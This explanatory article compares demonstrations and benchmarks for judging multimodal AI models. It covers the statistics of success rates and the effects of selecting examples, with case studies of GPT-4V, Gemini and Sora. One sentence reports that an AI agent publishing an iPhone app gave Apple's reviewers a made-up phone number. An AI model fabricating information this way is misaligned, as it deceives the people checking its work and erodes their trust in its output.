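# Demonstrations and benchmarks in the evaluation of multimodal AI models: how they differ and what each can establish

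## What demonstrations and benchmarks are, and what kinds of claim they can support

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles images, video or sound as well as text. A typical one builds on a large language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts. An encoder extracts features from a picture, a connector converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from the picture and the words. Some models also produce pictures. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems could create photorealistic images, short high-definition videos and musical pieces from a written request. The user's input, whether an instruction or a photograph with a question,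 is called the prompt.

Suppose a traveller photographs the timetable at a bus stop and asks a model when the next number 14 leaves after 17:20 on a Saturday. The right answer is 17:42. To get this answer by reading the timetable, the model has to find the block for route 14, pick the Saturday column and make out small print behind scratched glass.

A demonstration is one or more examples of a model's behaviour shown to readers or viewers, without a score over a defined set of cases. The traveller's screenshot is a demonstration, and so is a company's launch video. Research reports can also take this form, as a long 2023 report on OpenAI's GPT-4V did. Many demonstrations consist of curated examples, which someone either chose after seeing the result or designed to bring out an ability.

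The other way to evaluate a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Each item is one question or task, with its image or video and its reference answer. For example, a benchmark for reading timetables might have 900 photographs, each with one question and one correct departure time. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which adopted common tests in the late 1980s after years of disappointed promises. In 1966, for instance, two leading researchers had given students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. The classic benchmark had a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. Benchmarks for today's general-purpose models usually have no training part.

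### Five claims about one timetable

A correct reply to the traveller's question might lead someone to any of the following conclusions, which are easy to confuse:

1. The model can do this at least once. It has read a departure time from a photograph.
2. It does it at a certain rate, say on 60% of timetables.
3. It does it more often than another model.
4. It does it by using the image, and did not guess the time or recall it from its training data.
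5. It has abilities or faults that nobody thought to test. Perhaps it also translates the small print unasked, or overlooks a handwritten notice that the stop is closed.

Each of these kinds of claim needs different evidence. The second and third are statistical, and most technical terms in evaluation exist to deal with them.

### Estimating a success rate

A success rate is the share of trials in which the model solves the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a trial as a single attempt at an item. The rate means little until someone specifies which timetables it covers. The target population is all the cases a claim is meant to cover, and the tested cases should be drawn from it. It could be every printed timetable in good light, or every timetable that passengers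 photograph, including at night in the rain. A model could succeed on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, and both figures would be correct.

Since nobody can test every case, evaluators test a sample. In a simple random sample, every member of the population has the same chance of selection, so an easy timetable is as likely to be included as a hard one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify reading a benchmark score as an estimate of performance on new cases: the items are independent of the model (which rules out contamination, the presence of test items in its training data), they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. They add that weaker versions can suffice, but the sampling condition cannot be tested directly. It is also often an idealization. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly treats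 the questions as draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". Someone who collected timetable photographs from a web search would be sampling only the photographs that people had chosen to upload.

With that assumption in place, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the true value if evaluators repeated the exercise with fresh samples of the same size. For items marked simply right or wrong, with p the observed success rate and n the number of items, it is:

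standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 60% of the 900 timetable items correctly, p(1 − p) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by 900 gives about 0.00027, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.016 or 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval of plus or minus about 3.2 points, or roughly 57% to 63%. If evaluators drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items. With only 100 items, the interval around 60% would extend nearly 10 points either way.

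The formula relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that works poorly for small samples. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model gets five out of five answers right in a demonstration, p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The result looks certain, even though a model with a true success rate of 60% would get all five right about 8% of the time.

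Image benchmarks often include several questions about the same picture, and treating those questions as independent can also make the standard error too small. If the 900 questions came from only 90 photographs, ten to each, and the model tended to get all ten right or all ten wrong depending on the glare, the benchmark would provide something closer to 90 independent observations. If all ten answers were always right or wrong together, the standard error would be 5.2 points. Miller found this effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

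None of this arithmetic corrects for a badly chosen sample. A benchmark made up entirely of clean, well-lit timetables can give a precise estimate of performance only on timetables like those, however many it contains. A small standard error also does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

### Output that varies from run to run

Most models choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same photograph and question can produce 17:42 on one run and 17:24 on the next. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the International Network warns that some variation remains even at zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

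This makes one trial very weak evidence of a rate. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will usually answer correctly on the first attempt, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time will also do so in one of every twenty first attempts, and the traveller's screenshot would look the same. Repeating the question helps, but twenty runs on one photograph measure the success rate only for that photograph. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to inconsistency on the same question. More answers per question reduce only the second part, while new photographs reduce both. In his worked example, where difficulty varies evenly across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

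Models with the same average score can also behave differently. A model at 60% might read six timetables in ten perfectly every time and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 60% chance on each. A traveller could learn to work with the first model, for instance by taking a closer photograph, but would have to double-check every answer from the second. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a real example with text-only questions. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they answered each table question more consistently than each logic question.

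NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because they must account for which questions happened to be included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anyone choosing a model to read timetables that are not in the benchmark needs to know its generalized accuracy.

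Averaging over many items reduces the run-to-run variation in a benchmark score, but a single demonstration has nothing to average over. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each version of an Arabic-centred language model on every benchmark, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation between runs reached 4.2 points.

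### Scoring a time, a caption or a video

Measuring a success rate requires a way to tell success from failure. If each question offers four departure times, a short script can mark the answers. Fu and colleagues note that many benchmark builders reduce their tasks to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions to make results easy to quantify. But guessing can raise scores on such questions. A model that can read only 47% of the timetables and picks at random on the others will still score about 60%.

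Free-form answers remove most lucky guesses but are harder to mark. "17:42", "eighteen minutes to six" and "17:42, unless it's a public holiday" are all acceptable, but a script that looks for an exact match would reject two of them. Visual Question Answering, an early benchmark of free-form questions about images, has ten human answers for every question to capture this kind of variety (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*). Captions are even harder to mark. "A scratched timetable at a bus stop" and "Saturday departures for route 14" both describe the photograph correctly but have no words in common. If the task is to generate a ten-second video of the bus pulling away, there is no reference answer, and a judge has to weigh the motion of the wheels against the legibility of the route number and whether the bus still has the same number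 of windows at the end.

For such output, evaluators turn to human judges, or to another AI model that follows a rubric, a written list of scoring levels and what an answer must contain to reach each one. Fu and colleagues caution that model judges can score inaccurately, and the International Network recommends checking them against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the wish to automate can distort what evaluators choose to measure. A benchmark builder with a small budget will ask for the departure time and leave out the request to plan a trip to the hospital with one change, though that request may matter more to passengers. Demonstrations don't need automated scoring, because viewers can judge a video for themselves. But each viewer applies their own standard, and few will check the departure time against the operator's website.

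### Which approach suits which claim

In principle, a demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something at least once. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, defend small-sample tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) partly because an agent that succeeds "has demonstrated the capability". The demonstration has to be genuine, with a checked answer and a record of any human help. Failure is much less informative. The International AI Safety Report points out that performance depends heavily on which examples and prompts are used, which makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something. A model that misreads the timetable may succeed if the user first asks it to transcribe the Saturday column, and a low benchmark score does not rule out success with a different prompt either.

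Estimating a rate requires a benchmark, or at least repeated trials on a defined sample. Comparing models does too, and the differences between their scores are often less certain than they look. Suppose a second model scores 64% on the same 900 timetables. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the 4-point gap has an interval of about 4.5 points either way, which includes zero. But both models faced the same photographs, and Miller shows that comparing them question by question removes the part of the noise that comes from shared easy and hard items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the interval shrinks to about 3.2 points either way and excludes zero. Many published gaps are not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison and found this to be true of a third of the gaps between neighbours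 on the leaderboard. Two side-by-side demonstrations provide far less evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that their own kind of test is not useful for comparing the accuracy of different agents.

A simple demonstration or benchmark cannot establish that the model used the image. A model could give one correct time by guessing or remembering a timetable, and it could give 540 correct times out of 900 without using the images if the questions reveal enough about the answers. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that many existing multimodal benchmarks contain problems that models can solve from the text alone. To test whether the model used the image, an evaluator can withhold the photograph, or change 17:42 to 17:47 in it, then ask again and compare the answers. One such comparison makes a good demonstration, and a benchmark can be built from several hundred.

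Open-ended observation is better suited than a benchmark to finding unexpected behaviour, because a benchmark contains only items that somebody thought of beforehand. Mark Przybocki of NIST, quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, makes this case for adversarial testing and for trials with human users, which can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". Benchmarks can also reveal unexpected behaviour if someone reads the transcripts as well as the total scores. Kapoor and colleagues found an unexpected fault when they had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number, which the team discovered only afterwards. They completed the full task only once, so it is unknown how often an agent would do the same.

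## Collections of examples chosen by researchers

Some researchers rely entirely on open-ended observation and publish long reports that consist mainly of prompts and answers. In the well-known *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described early experiments with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, they showed it solving novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Their title presents these results as a first glimpse of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Critics have mostly disputed that conclusion rather than the examples themselves. François Chollet, for instance, had already argued in 2019 that good test results show skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, but not necessarily a general ability to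 reason.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warned that conditions were ideal for seeing spurious "sparks" of AGI. Their experiments found that even very simple models hold internal information that predicts facts about the outside world, so finding such information in a language model is no evidence of AGI. These experiments don't address the tasks that GPT-4 solved. But the paper also reviewed research showing that people tend to look for meaningful patterns and to see human qualities in machines, and someone reading page after page of successes may easily do both.

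The closest equivalent for images is *The Dawn of LMMs* (large multimodal models), by Yang, Li and colleagues (2023). OpenAI had given these seven Microsoft researchers early access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Most of the report's 124 figures show prompts with the model's answers. The subjects include receipts, X-rays, memes, IQ puzzles and online shopping.

### Why the researchers did without benchmarks

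Yang and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are the standard approach but give several reasons for not using them. GPT-4V's captions were much richer than the reference captions in existing datasets, so a program that compares wording could give a good caption a low score. OpenAI had also published little about the training data, so the researchers could not rule out contamination. They also wanted breadth, and single examples can cover far more subjects and ways of prompting than new benchmarks that take the same effort. They call such benchmarks the ideal solution but leave them to future work, and they accept that their own design is "less rigorous".

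Of the arguments for chosen examples, only their wider range of tasks favours them over a small new benchmark. A benchmark can still test a model that writes rich captions, because some questions, such as how many apples are in a photograph, have one right answer. A hundred new photographs would also be as safe from contamination as one.

### Precautions against memory and hints

In any report of this kind, a success might come from memory or from a hint in the prompt. The researchers therefore wrote their text queries from scratch and tried to use images that were either not accessible online or dated after April 2023, such as a photograph of Joe Biden at the 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima. They disclose some exceptions. The medical images in one group of examples came from the internet, and the pictures for the school science questions came from a published dataset, so these images, and questions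 about them, may have been in GPT-4V's training data.

Testing a model on a new photograph only partly separates what it sees from what it remembers. GPT-4V identified the Space Needle in Seattle and added that it was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The model needed the image to identify the tower, but once it had the name, it could recall the history from memory.

By default, the researchers used zero-shot prompts, which contain an instruction but no worked examples, because a worked example can reveal part of the answer. They also asked the model for its reasons, to validate that it had the ability being tested. This check is limited because a stated reason is only more output from the same model. In one case they gave GPT-4V a table of exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision, circled some rows, and asked which one showed a different trend. The model correctly picked a chemistry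 exam on which the version without vision had done better, by 38 points to 36. It explained that this version had scored lower in every other row, but the two versions had tied in six of the other ten. Asking for reasons can still expose a lucky answer if the reason is bad, but a good reason does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

### Could a few failed trials hide a real ability?

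Yang and colleagues say that they mainly show "selected interesting qualitative examples", that some complex cases may work only with specially designed prompts, and that the abilities shown may not hold consistently across samples. They defend this approach by saying that they wanted to record potential abilities that people might otherwise overlook after a few unsuccessful trials, rather than list reliable functions.

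This defence is logically sound, since failure with one prompt does not rule out success with another. But it applies only if the eventual success is genuine, and two of the report's own examples show how hard that is to determine.

In the first example, the researchers asked GPT-4V to count the apples in a photograph of 11. It answered 12, and did so again when they added "Let's think step-by-step" to the request. Asked to count row by row, it gave the right total but miscounted two of the rows. When they told it to count the rows, then the apples in each, and then add them up, it answered 15. Finally, they told it that it was an expert in counting and should go row by row to be sure of the right answer, and it answered 11 with every row correct.

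The researchers attribute the last prompt's success to its explicit request for good performance. But they show only one answer to each prompt, and GPT-4V could give different answers to the same prompt. Elsewhere in their report, three runs of an identical question about a photograph of boats produced counts of 4, 4 and 6. A model that was right on a third of its attempts, whatever the wording, would usually succeed at least once in five. To find out whether the wording mattered, the researchers would have had to repeat each prompt and then test the most successful one on other photographs. They also knew that the answer was 11, whereas a user who did not know could not have told which of the five replies was right.

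The second example is a photograph of a car's speedometer showing about 9 miles per hour. The model gave readings of 22, 30, 40 and 40 in response to four zero-shot prompts. The researchers then added a worked example with a different dial, and the model answered 71. When they used another worked example instead, it answered 49. When they supplied both examples, it answered "around 9 mph".

The wording of the answers casts doubt on this success. One worked example read its dial as 29 because the needle was close to 30 but not quite there. Given only that example, GPT-4V answered 49 because the pointer was close to 50 but not quite there. The other example read 91, just past 90, and the model answered 71, just past 70. Its correct answer was 9, again because the pointer was close to 10 but not quite there. The model seems to have copied the last digit and the reasoning from an example each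 time and supplied only the region of the dial. It found the right region on the seventh attempt, which is much less than reading the needle to within a mile per hour. The researchers preferred zero-shot prompts because information can leak from examples into answers in this way, though they present this case as an illustration of what worked examples can add.

The researchers deserve credit for printing the failures, which make this criticism possible. For most of the other examples, they do not report how many prompts or images they tried first. They also tend to explain failures differently from successes. When GPT-4V counted 12 people in a picture of 11, they suggested that their limited prompt might be responsible, although they also acknowledged that the model struggles with hidden objects and cluttered scenes. If every success counts as evidence of an ability and every failure is blamed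 on the prompt, no result can show that the model lacks the ability.

Some captions also make stronger claims than the paper's introduction supports. One says that GPT-4V "can reliably identify and read the emotions of people" from their faces, based on four photographs. A model that was right half the time would get all four right in one of every sixteen such sets. The answers are also hard to mark wrong. For one face, for example, the model suggested anger, frustration, disgust or contempt.

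### Drawing on the picture

The report's most influential finding was probably what Yang and colleagues call visual referring prompting. The user marks part of the image, for instance by circling an object, adding an arrow or writing a question beside it, instead of describing that part in words. In one example the researchers wrote questions next to a side and an angle of a right-angled triangle, and GPT-4V calculated both. In another they pointed to a bottle of beer on a restaurant table. The model described the bottle and mentioned the objects around it, which a cropped picture of the bottle would not have shown.

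The researchers compared marking the bottle on the image with giving its position as four coordinates. When given the coordinates, GPT-4V found the bottle but also described a napkin and a water bottle outside the region. The researchers concluded that drawn marks worked more reliably than coordinates with the prompts they had tried. However, much of this evidence comes from the same seaside restaurant, so there are fewer independent observations than examples.

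A benchmark that pairs photographs with typed questions could not have revealed this behaviour, because nobody draws on the photographs. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) had already explored drawing circles, boxes and arrows on images to direct CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Some older datasets also had marked regions, and the researchers took a few examples from one of these datasets. According to *List Items One by One* (2024), the new finding was that a more powerful model could handle more complicated prompts, including hand drawings, written text and combinations of these.

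Other researchers soon developed the technique, and the survey *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes several of the resulting methods. One is Set-of-Mark, which places numbered tags on the objects in an image so that the model can refer to them by number. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023) reports that no existing dataset combined arbitrary marks with instructions and answers, so it introduces one with 520,000 image-text pairs and a model trained on it.

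Measuring the technique gave a less flattering picture than the examples had. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VRPTEST*, collected 174 questions about images and used software to produce variants with different marks, 2,275 image-question pairs in all. They compared three ways of asking: with no mark, with a mark on the image but the question in text, and with both the mark and the question on the image. GPT-4V's accuracy, tested through OpenAI's programming interface, was as follows:

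| Type of question | No mark | Mark on image, question in text | Mark and question on image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ puzzles (40 originals) | 32.5% | 15% | 35% |
| Reasoning (124 originals) | 56% | 48% | 59.6% |

Putting everything on the image helped slightly, but the gain on the IQ puzzles amounted to one puzzle in forty. Adding a mark alone cut the score on the same puzzles by more than half. Li and colleagues examined the questions that the model answered correctly without a mark but not with one. In over 78% of these cases, the model's reply to the marked version was a request for more information, for instance about the red box. They counted these requests as failures because their test allowed only one reply. In a real conversation the user could have explained the box, so the score probably understates how useful marks are in practice. Even so, someone who had seen only the published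 examples is unlikely to have expected a mark to lower the score so much.

This benchmark is also relevant to the argument about effort, because Li and colleagues collected their data within twelve days in October 2023 and report a total budget of $840. Once somebody had noticed the technique, a small team could afford to measure it. A benchmark for every subject in the Microsoft report would have taken much more work.

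Later models remained sensitive to how the marks look. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16 styles of marker. Changing only the style could change a model's accuracy by up to 21%. In judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera, Llama 4 Scout did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and worse with blue ones. No style was best for every model. An example in which a red circle works is therefore poor evidence about blue squares, and a benchmark with only one style of marker has the same weakness.

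### Giving Gemini the same cases

In December 2023, soon after Google introduced its Gemini models, Qi, Fang and colleagues compared Gemini Pro with GPT-4V in *Gemini vs GPT-4V*. Except in one section on combining the models, they took all their images from the earlier Microsoft report, along with its prompts and GPT-4V's published answers, and set Gemini Pro's answers beside them. They judged the models comparable at basic image recognition and GPT-4V "slightly stronger" overall. They considered GPT-4V more accurate and concise, while Gemini gave longer answers with related pictures and links.

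Qi and colleagues compared Gemini with GPT-4V on cases that the Microsoft team had assembled while exploring GPT-4V, often because its answers were interesting. Gemini's answers had not been selected this way. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of success on every case, and someone keeps only the cases that the first one got right. The first model then has a perfect record, while the second still succeeds about 60% of the time. The Microsoft report also includes failures, so the distortion is smaller than in this example, but nobody knows how large it is. Qi and colleagues reused GPT-4V's old answers. Running it again on the same cases would have given some idea of the distortion, because any drop in its success rate would have shown how much selection had raised it.

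The prompts raise a similar problem. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these were tailored to GPT-4V, and they adjusted some of them when Gemini's responses were unsatisfactory. This was a reasonable way to try to be fair, but it gave Gemini extra attempts at some cases after the researchers had seen it fail. The original selection favored GPT-4V and the retries favored Gemini, and there is no reason to expect these advantages to cancel out.

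Gemini also accepted only one image at a time. For tasks with several images, the researchers had to merge them into a single picture, which they suggest may have hurt Gemini's performance on abstract shapes made from puzzle pieces. A gap between the two models on such a task could come from their ability or from the merged picture. This distinction matters for any claim about which model understood images better, though it may not have mattered to a customer choosing between the two products in 2023.

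Without a scoring rule fixed in advance, the researchers also judged the answers generously. Shown the Manhattan Bridge, Gemini called it the Brooklyn Bridge and gave that bridge's length and year of completion, yet the researchers wrote in the caption that both models "excel at accurately identifying landmarks". Gemini also described a plate of four Cajun dishes as gumbo, which was only one of the four, and the researchers wrote that both models performed well on food. Because they printed the answers in full, readers can correct such judgements themselves, which they could not do from a table of scores.

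Some of the researchers' conclusions do not depend much on how the cases were chosen. The limit of one image at a time is a property of the system, and a few attempts are enough to discover it. Gemini's tendency to write at length appears in answer after answer, on very different subjects. To support the overall ranking, however, the researchers would have needed cases chosen without regard to either model's answers, the same number of attempts for each model, and marking rules set beforehand.

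### What a collection of cases can establish

Like a single demonstration, a collection such as the Microsoft one can establish that a model has done certain things at least once, if memory, hints and luck are unlikely explanations. An open-ended answer with many correct details is stronger evidence than a correct count of 11 apples, which a model can easily get by chance. Similarly, a failure such as Gemini's mistake about the bridge shows that the model could make such a mistake, but not how often it does.

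The collection can also show the model's range. Before 2023, few people would have thought to give one model a tax receipt, a tangram and a page of sushi-making photographs in the wrong order. One success in each of many fields shows that the model accepts many kinds of task, though it may still be unreliable at all of them. The radiology examples in the report, for instance, are weak evidence of the model's medical ability until specialists have judged them.

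Collections of chosen examples are most useful for generating hypotheses. When Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4V pictures of defective products, it found holes in a hazelnut and dents in a car bumper, but in a picture of a car wheel it mentioned the dirt and missed the damaged rim. They then added a picture of a product without defects and refined the prompt, and the model found the defects in all three cases it had failed before. This suggests that a reference picture helps, although the prompt also changed.

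A factory cannot learn from this demonstration how often the model would be right. The researchers chose only defective products, so a model that reported a fault in every product could have looked just as impressive. To estimate the rates of missed defects and false alarms, the factory would need a sample from its own production line, including the many parts without defects. To choose between two models, it would need to test both on the same sample.

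## How selecting examples changes what they show

The Microsoft report includes the wrong answers that GPT-4V gave before it counted the apples correctly. Most demonstrations leave out such failures, but readers need to know how many attempts the presenter made to judge how strong the evidence from one success is.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails on any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and on all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case it succeeds at least once, so:

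chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Evaluators call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. If a model reads a bus timetable correctly 10% of the time and a traveller asks it 20 times, the chance that every answer is wrong is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The traveller therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer to post. Even a model with a 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

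A viewer wants to know whether the model's success rate is 90% or 10%, and initially considers the two equally likely. If the traveller asked once and posted whatever came back, a correct answer was nine times as likely at the higher rate, so the viewer should be 90% confident in that rate. If the traveller asked 20 times and posted a success, a model with the higher rate was practically certain to produce one, but a model with the lower rate also had an 88% chance. The same screenshot is then only about 1.14 times as likely (1 / 0.88) at the higher rate, so the viewer should be only 53% confident in the higher rate.

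If the viewer doesn't know the number of attempts, the screenshot is nearly as weak as evidence as it would be if the viewer knew there were 20. If the viewer thinks it equally likely that the traveller asked once or 20 times, the screenshot favours the better model by about 1.9 to 1. Reporting the number can reverse the conclusion. If the traveller mentions that the first success came on the seventh attempt, the evidence favours the worse model by about 59,000 to 1, because a model with a 90% success rate would almost never fail six times in a row.

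Selecting examples can hide a real difference between models. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version given extra training that rewarded images for passing an automatic check. About four fifths of the 398 prompts did not specify an object's position. On these, a person who looked through up to three images from the original model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the retrained model was correct. A gallery of the original model's best of three would therefore have looked about as accurate as an unselected gallery from the retrained model.

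Selection helped less on prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. A person choosing from eight of the original model's images found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the retrained model was correct for 92%. But a presenter could have generated many more than eight images. The original model failed all 128 attempts at each of 20 prompts that the retrained model solved, but it solved half of those prompts when given 1,024 attempts at each.

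Selection is not misleading if the product also does it for users. An app could generate 16 images for every request and return the one that a second AI model rates highest, at about 16 times the cost of a single image by Bhatnagar's estimate. But if a presenter chose the image by eye, users will have to choose among the images themselves.

### What a presenter can choose

Picking the best of several answers is only one way to select. Presenters can also choose the prompt, the input and the task, and they can edit the result:

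| What the presenter selects or changes | Example with the timetable | What a viewer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ask the same question 20 times and post a correct answer | The numbers of attempts and successes |
| Prompt | Try five wordings and show the one that works | The exact wording, and how it does on new photographs |
| Input | Use a clean, well-lit timetable | Results on a sample of ordinary photographs |
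| Task | Show timetables and leave out route maps, which the model misreads | Results on tasks that somebody else chose |
| Recording | Cut a long pause and replace a typed question with a spoken one | The original prompt and the unedited recording |

Running the same prompt again on the same photograph can expose selection among outputs, but not among inputs.

These choices also multiply. Five wordings, four photographs and three runs of each combination make 60 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the presenter would have a 95% chance of at least one success. They could truthfully say they had run the successful combination only three times.

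Viewers can rarely tell from the examples alone whether they were selected. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied this problem in a related field, explanations that tell people what would have changed an automated decision. Quality scores did not reliably reveal cherry-picking, partly because they often varied more with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, than with the cherry-picking. Publishing the seed does not solve the problem, since someone could try many seeds and disclose only the favourable ones. The paper therefore recommends reducing the number of hidden choices rather than trying to detect them afterwards.

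Many researchers already suspect that published images are cherry-picked, and a user study in *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) found that this assumption was general. But readers who suspect selection still can't tell whether a picture is the best of three or the best of 3,000. *MedForj* (2025), a paper on models that generate three-dimensional brain scans, shows three uncurated scans from each training method, using the same three seeds throughout, along with each method's worst-scoring scan. Some of the heads have implausible anatomy, and a curated gallery could easily have left them out.

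### Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Google released this video on 6 December 2023 with its first Gemini models. A person draws, gestures and moves objects around on a table while talking to an AI voice that answers almost at once. Gemini appears to recognise a duck while the person is still drawing it, follow a ball under shuffled cups and invent a guessing game with a map. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video and wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, 2023).

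The video did not show a live conversation. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google confirmed that it had made the demo "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a company blog post published the same day as the video, gives some of the prompts, which often contain more help than those in the video.

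In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. Chen gave Gemini still images of all three gestures, with the written question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." When Chen had shown it only the fist, it had described a person knocking on a wooden door. For the cup game, Chen explained the three positions and supplied two worked examples that stated where the ball was after each swap. Gemini then got a new swap right. Chen added that it would not always succeed and that swapping two empty cups sometimes led to errors, but gave no success rate.

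The written prompt for the map game set out the rules and included an example of a wrong guess and a right one, so Gemini did not invent the game, as the BBC pointed out. In another scene, the speaker asks whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order. The written prompt in the blog post also included an instruction to consider the distance from the Sun. TechCrunch, which called the video fake, reported that Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind later showed a sequence of prompts without that hint, although those prompts described Gemini as an expert on planets. Google therefore had at least two ways to prompt for this answer, and it did not report how many attempts it made with either.

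*Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) lists the disclosures Google made. Text at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout." In the description, which viewers had to expand, Google explained that it had reduced the delay before answers and shortened the answers, and it linked to the blog post. Someone who watched the video without opening the description would have learned that it was abridged, but not that the model had received typed text and still pictures.

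Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Vinyals said it illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like" and was intended to inspire developers. The answers did come from the model, and recognising a game from three still pictures and a hint was a notable ability in 2023. But Vinyals was describing a forecast, whereas Pichai had presented the video as a view of existing capabilities.

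Editing of this kind weakens a demonstration more than selecting the best output does. A success picked from 1,000 attempts still shows that the model succeeded once. By Google's account, Gemini responded to a typed hint about still images, not to a silent, live series of gestures, so the video cannot establish that the model could interpret such a series even once.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, so that it would no longer appear in search results but could still be viewed with the blog post. The NAD did not review the claims on their merits,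 so it did not decide whether the video was misleading. It said it would treat the claims, for compliance purposes, as if it had recommended discontinuing them. Mon adds that the NAD was not concerned that the video would mislead consumers who saw it with the blog post.

### How much footage went into "Air Head"

Presenters seldom reveal how much material they discarded, but the Toronto company shy kids did so for "Air Head", a 2024 short film made with an early version of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model. Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, said in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024) that the team had made "hundreds of generations at 10 to 20 seconds a piece" for about a minute and a half of finished footage. He guessed that they had generated 300 times as much material as they used.

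These two figures are not quite consistent. At 300 to 1, 90 seconds of film would require 27,000 seconds of material, or at least 1,350 clips. With 500 clips of 15 seconds each, the ratio would be about 83 to 1. Cederberg warned, "My math is bad", so the 300 to 1 ratio is best read as a rough sign that the team discarded nearly everything.

The team gathered plenty of footage and then found a story in it, as documentary makers do, so some of the discarded clips may have been good. The ratio would therefore not be a failure rate even if it were exact. Cederberg's estimate that a request for a camera pan worked about six times out of ten is closer to a success rate, but it is also only an impression.

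The team also edited the clips they kept. They recoloured the balloon, removed faces that had appeared on it, adjusted the speed of clips that had come out in slow motion and created one upward camera movement by cropping. OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), the page presenting the film, stated that the artists had edited their videos and were free to modify what Sora generated. "Air Head" is good evidence that three skilled people could make such a film with Sora in about two weeks, but much weaker evidence of what a user would get from a single prompt.

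### Chosen failures

People who look for failures can select their examples too. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts, so a determined critic will probably find a failure to post. One genuine failure refutes the claim that the model always succeeds, and if the task is reading the dose on a medicine label, that may be reason enough for caution. But a screenshot of one failure doesn't show whether the model misreads one label in two or one in 1,000.

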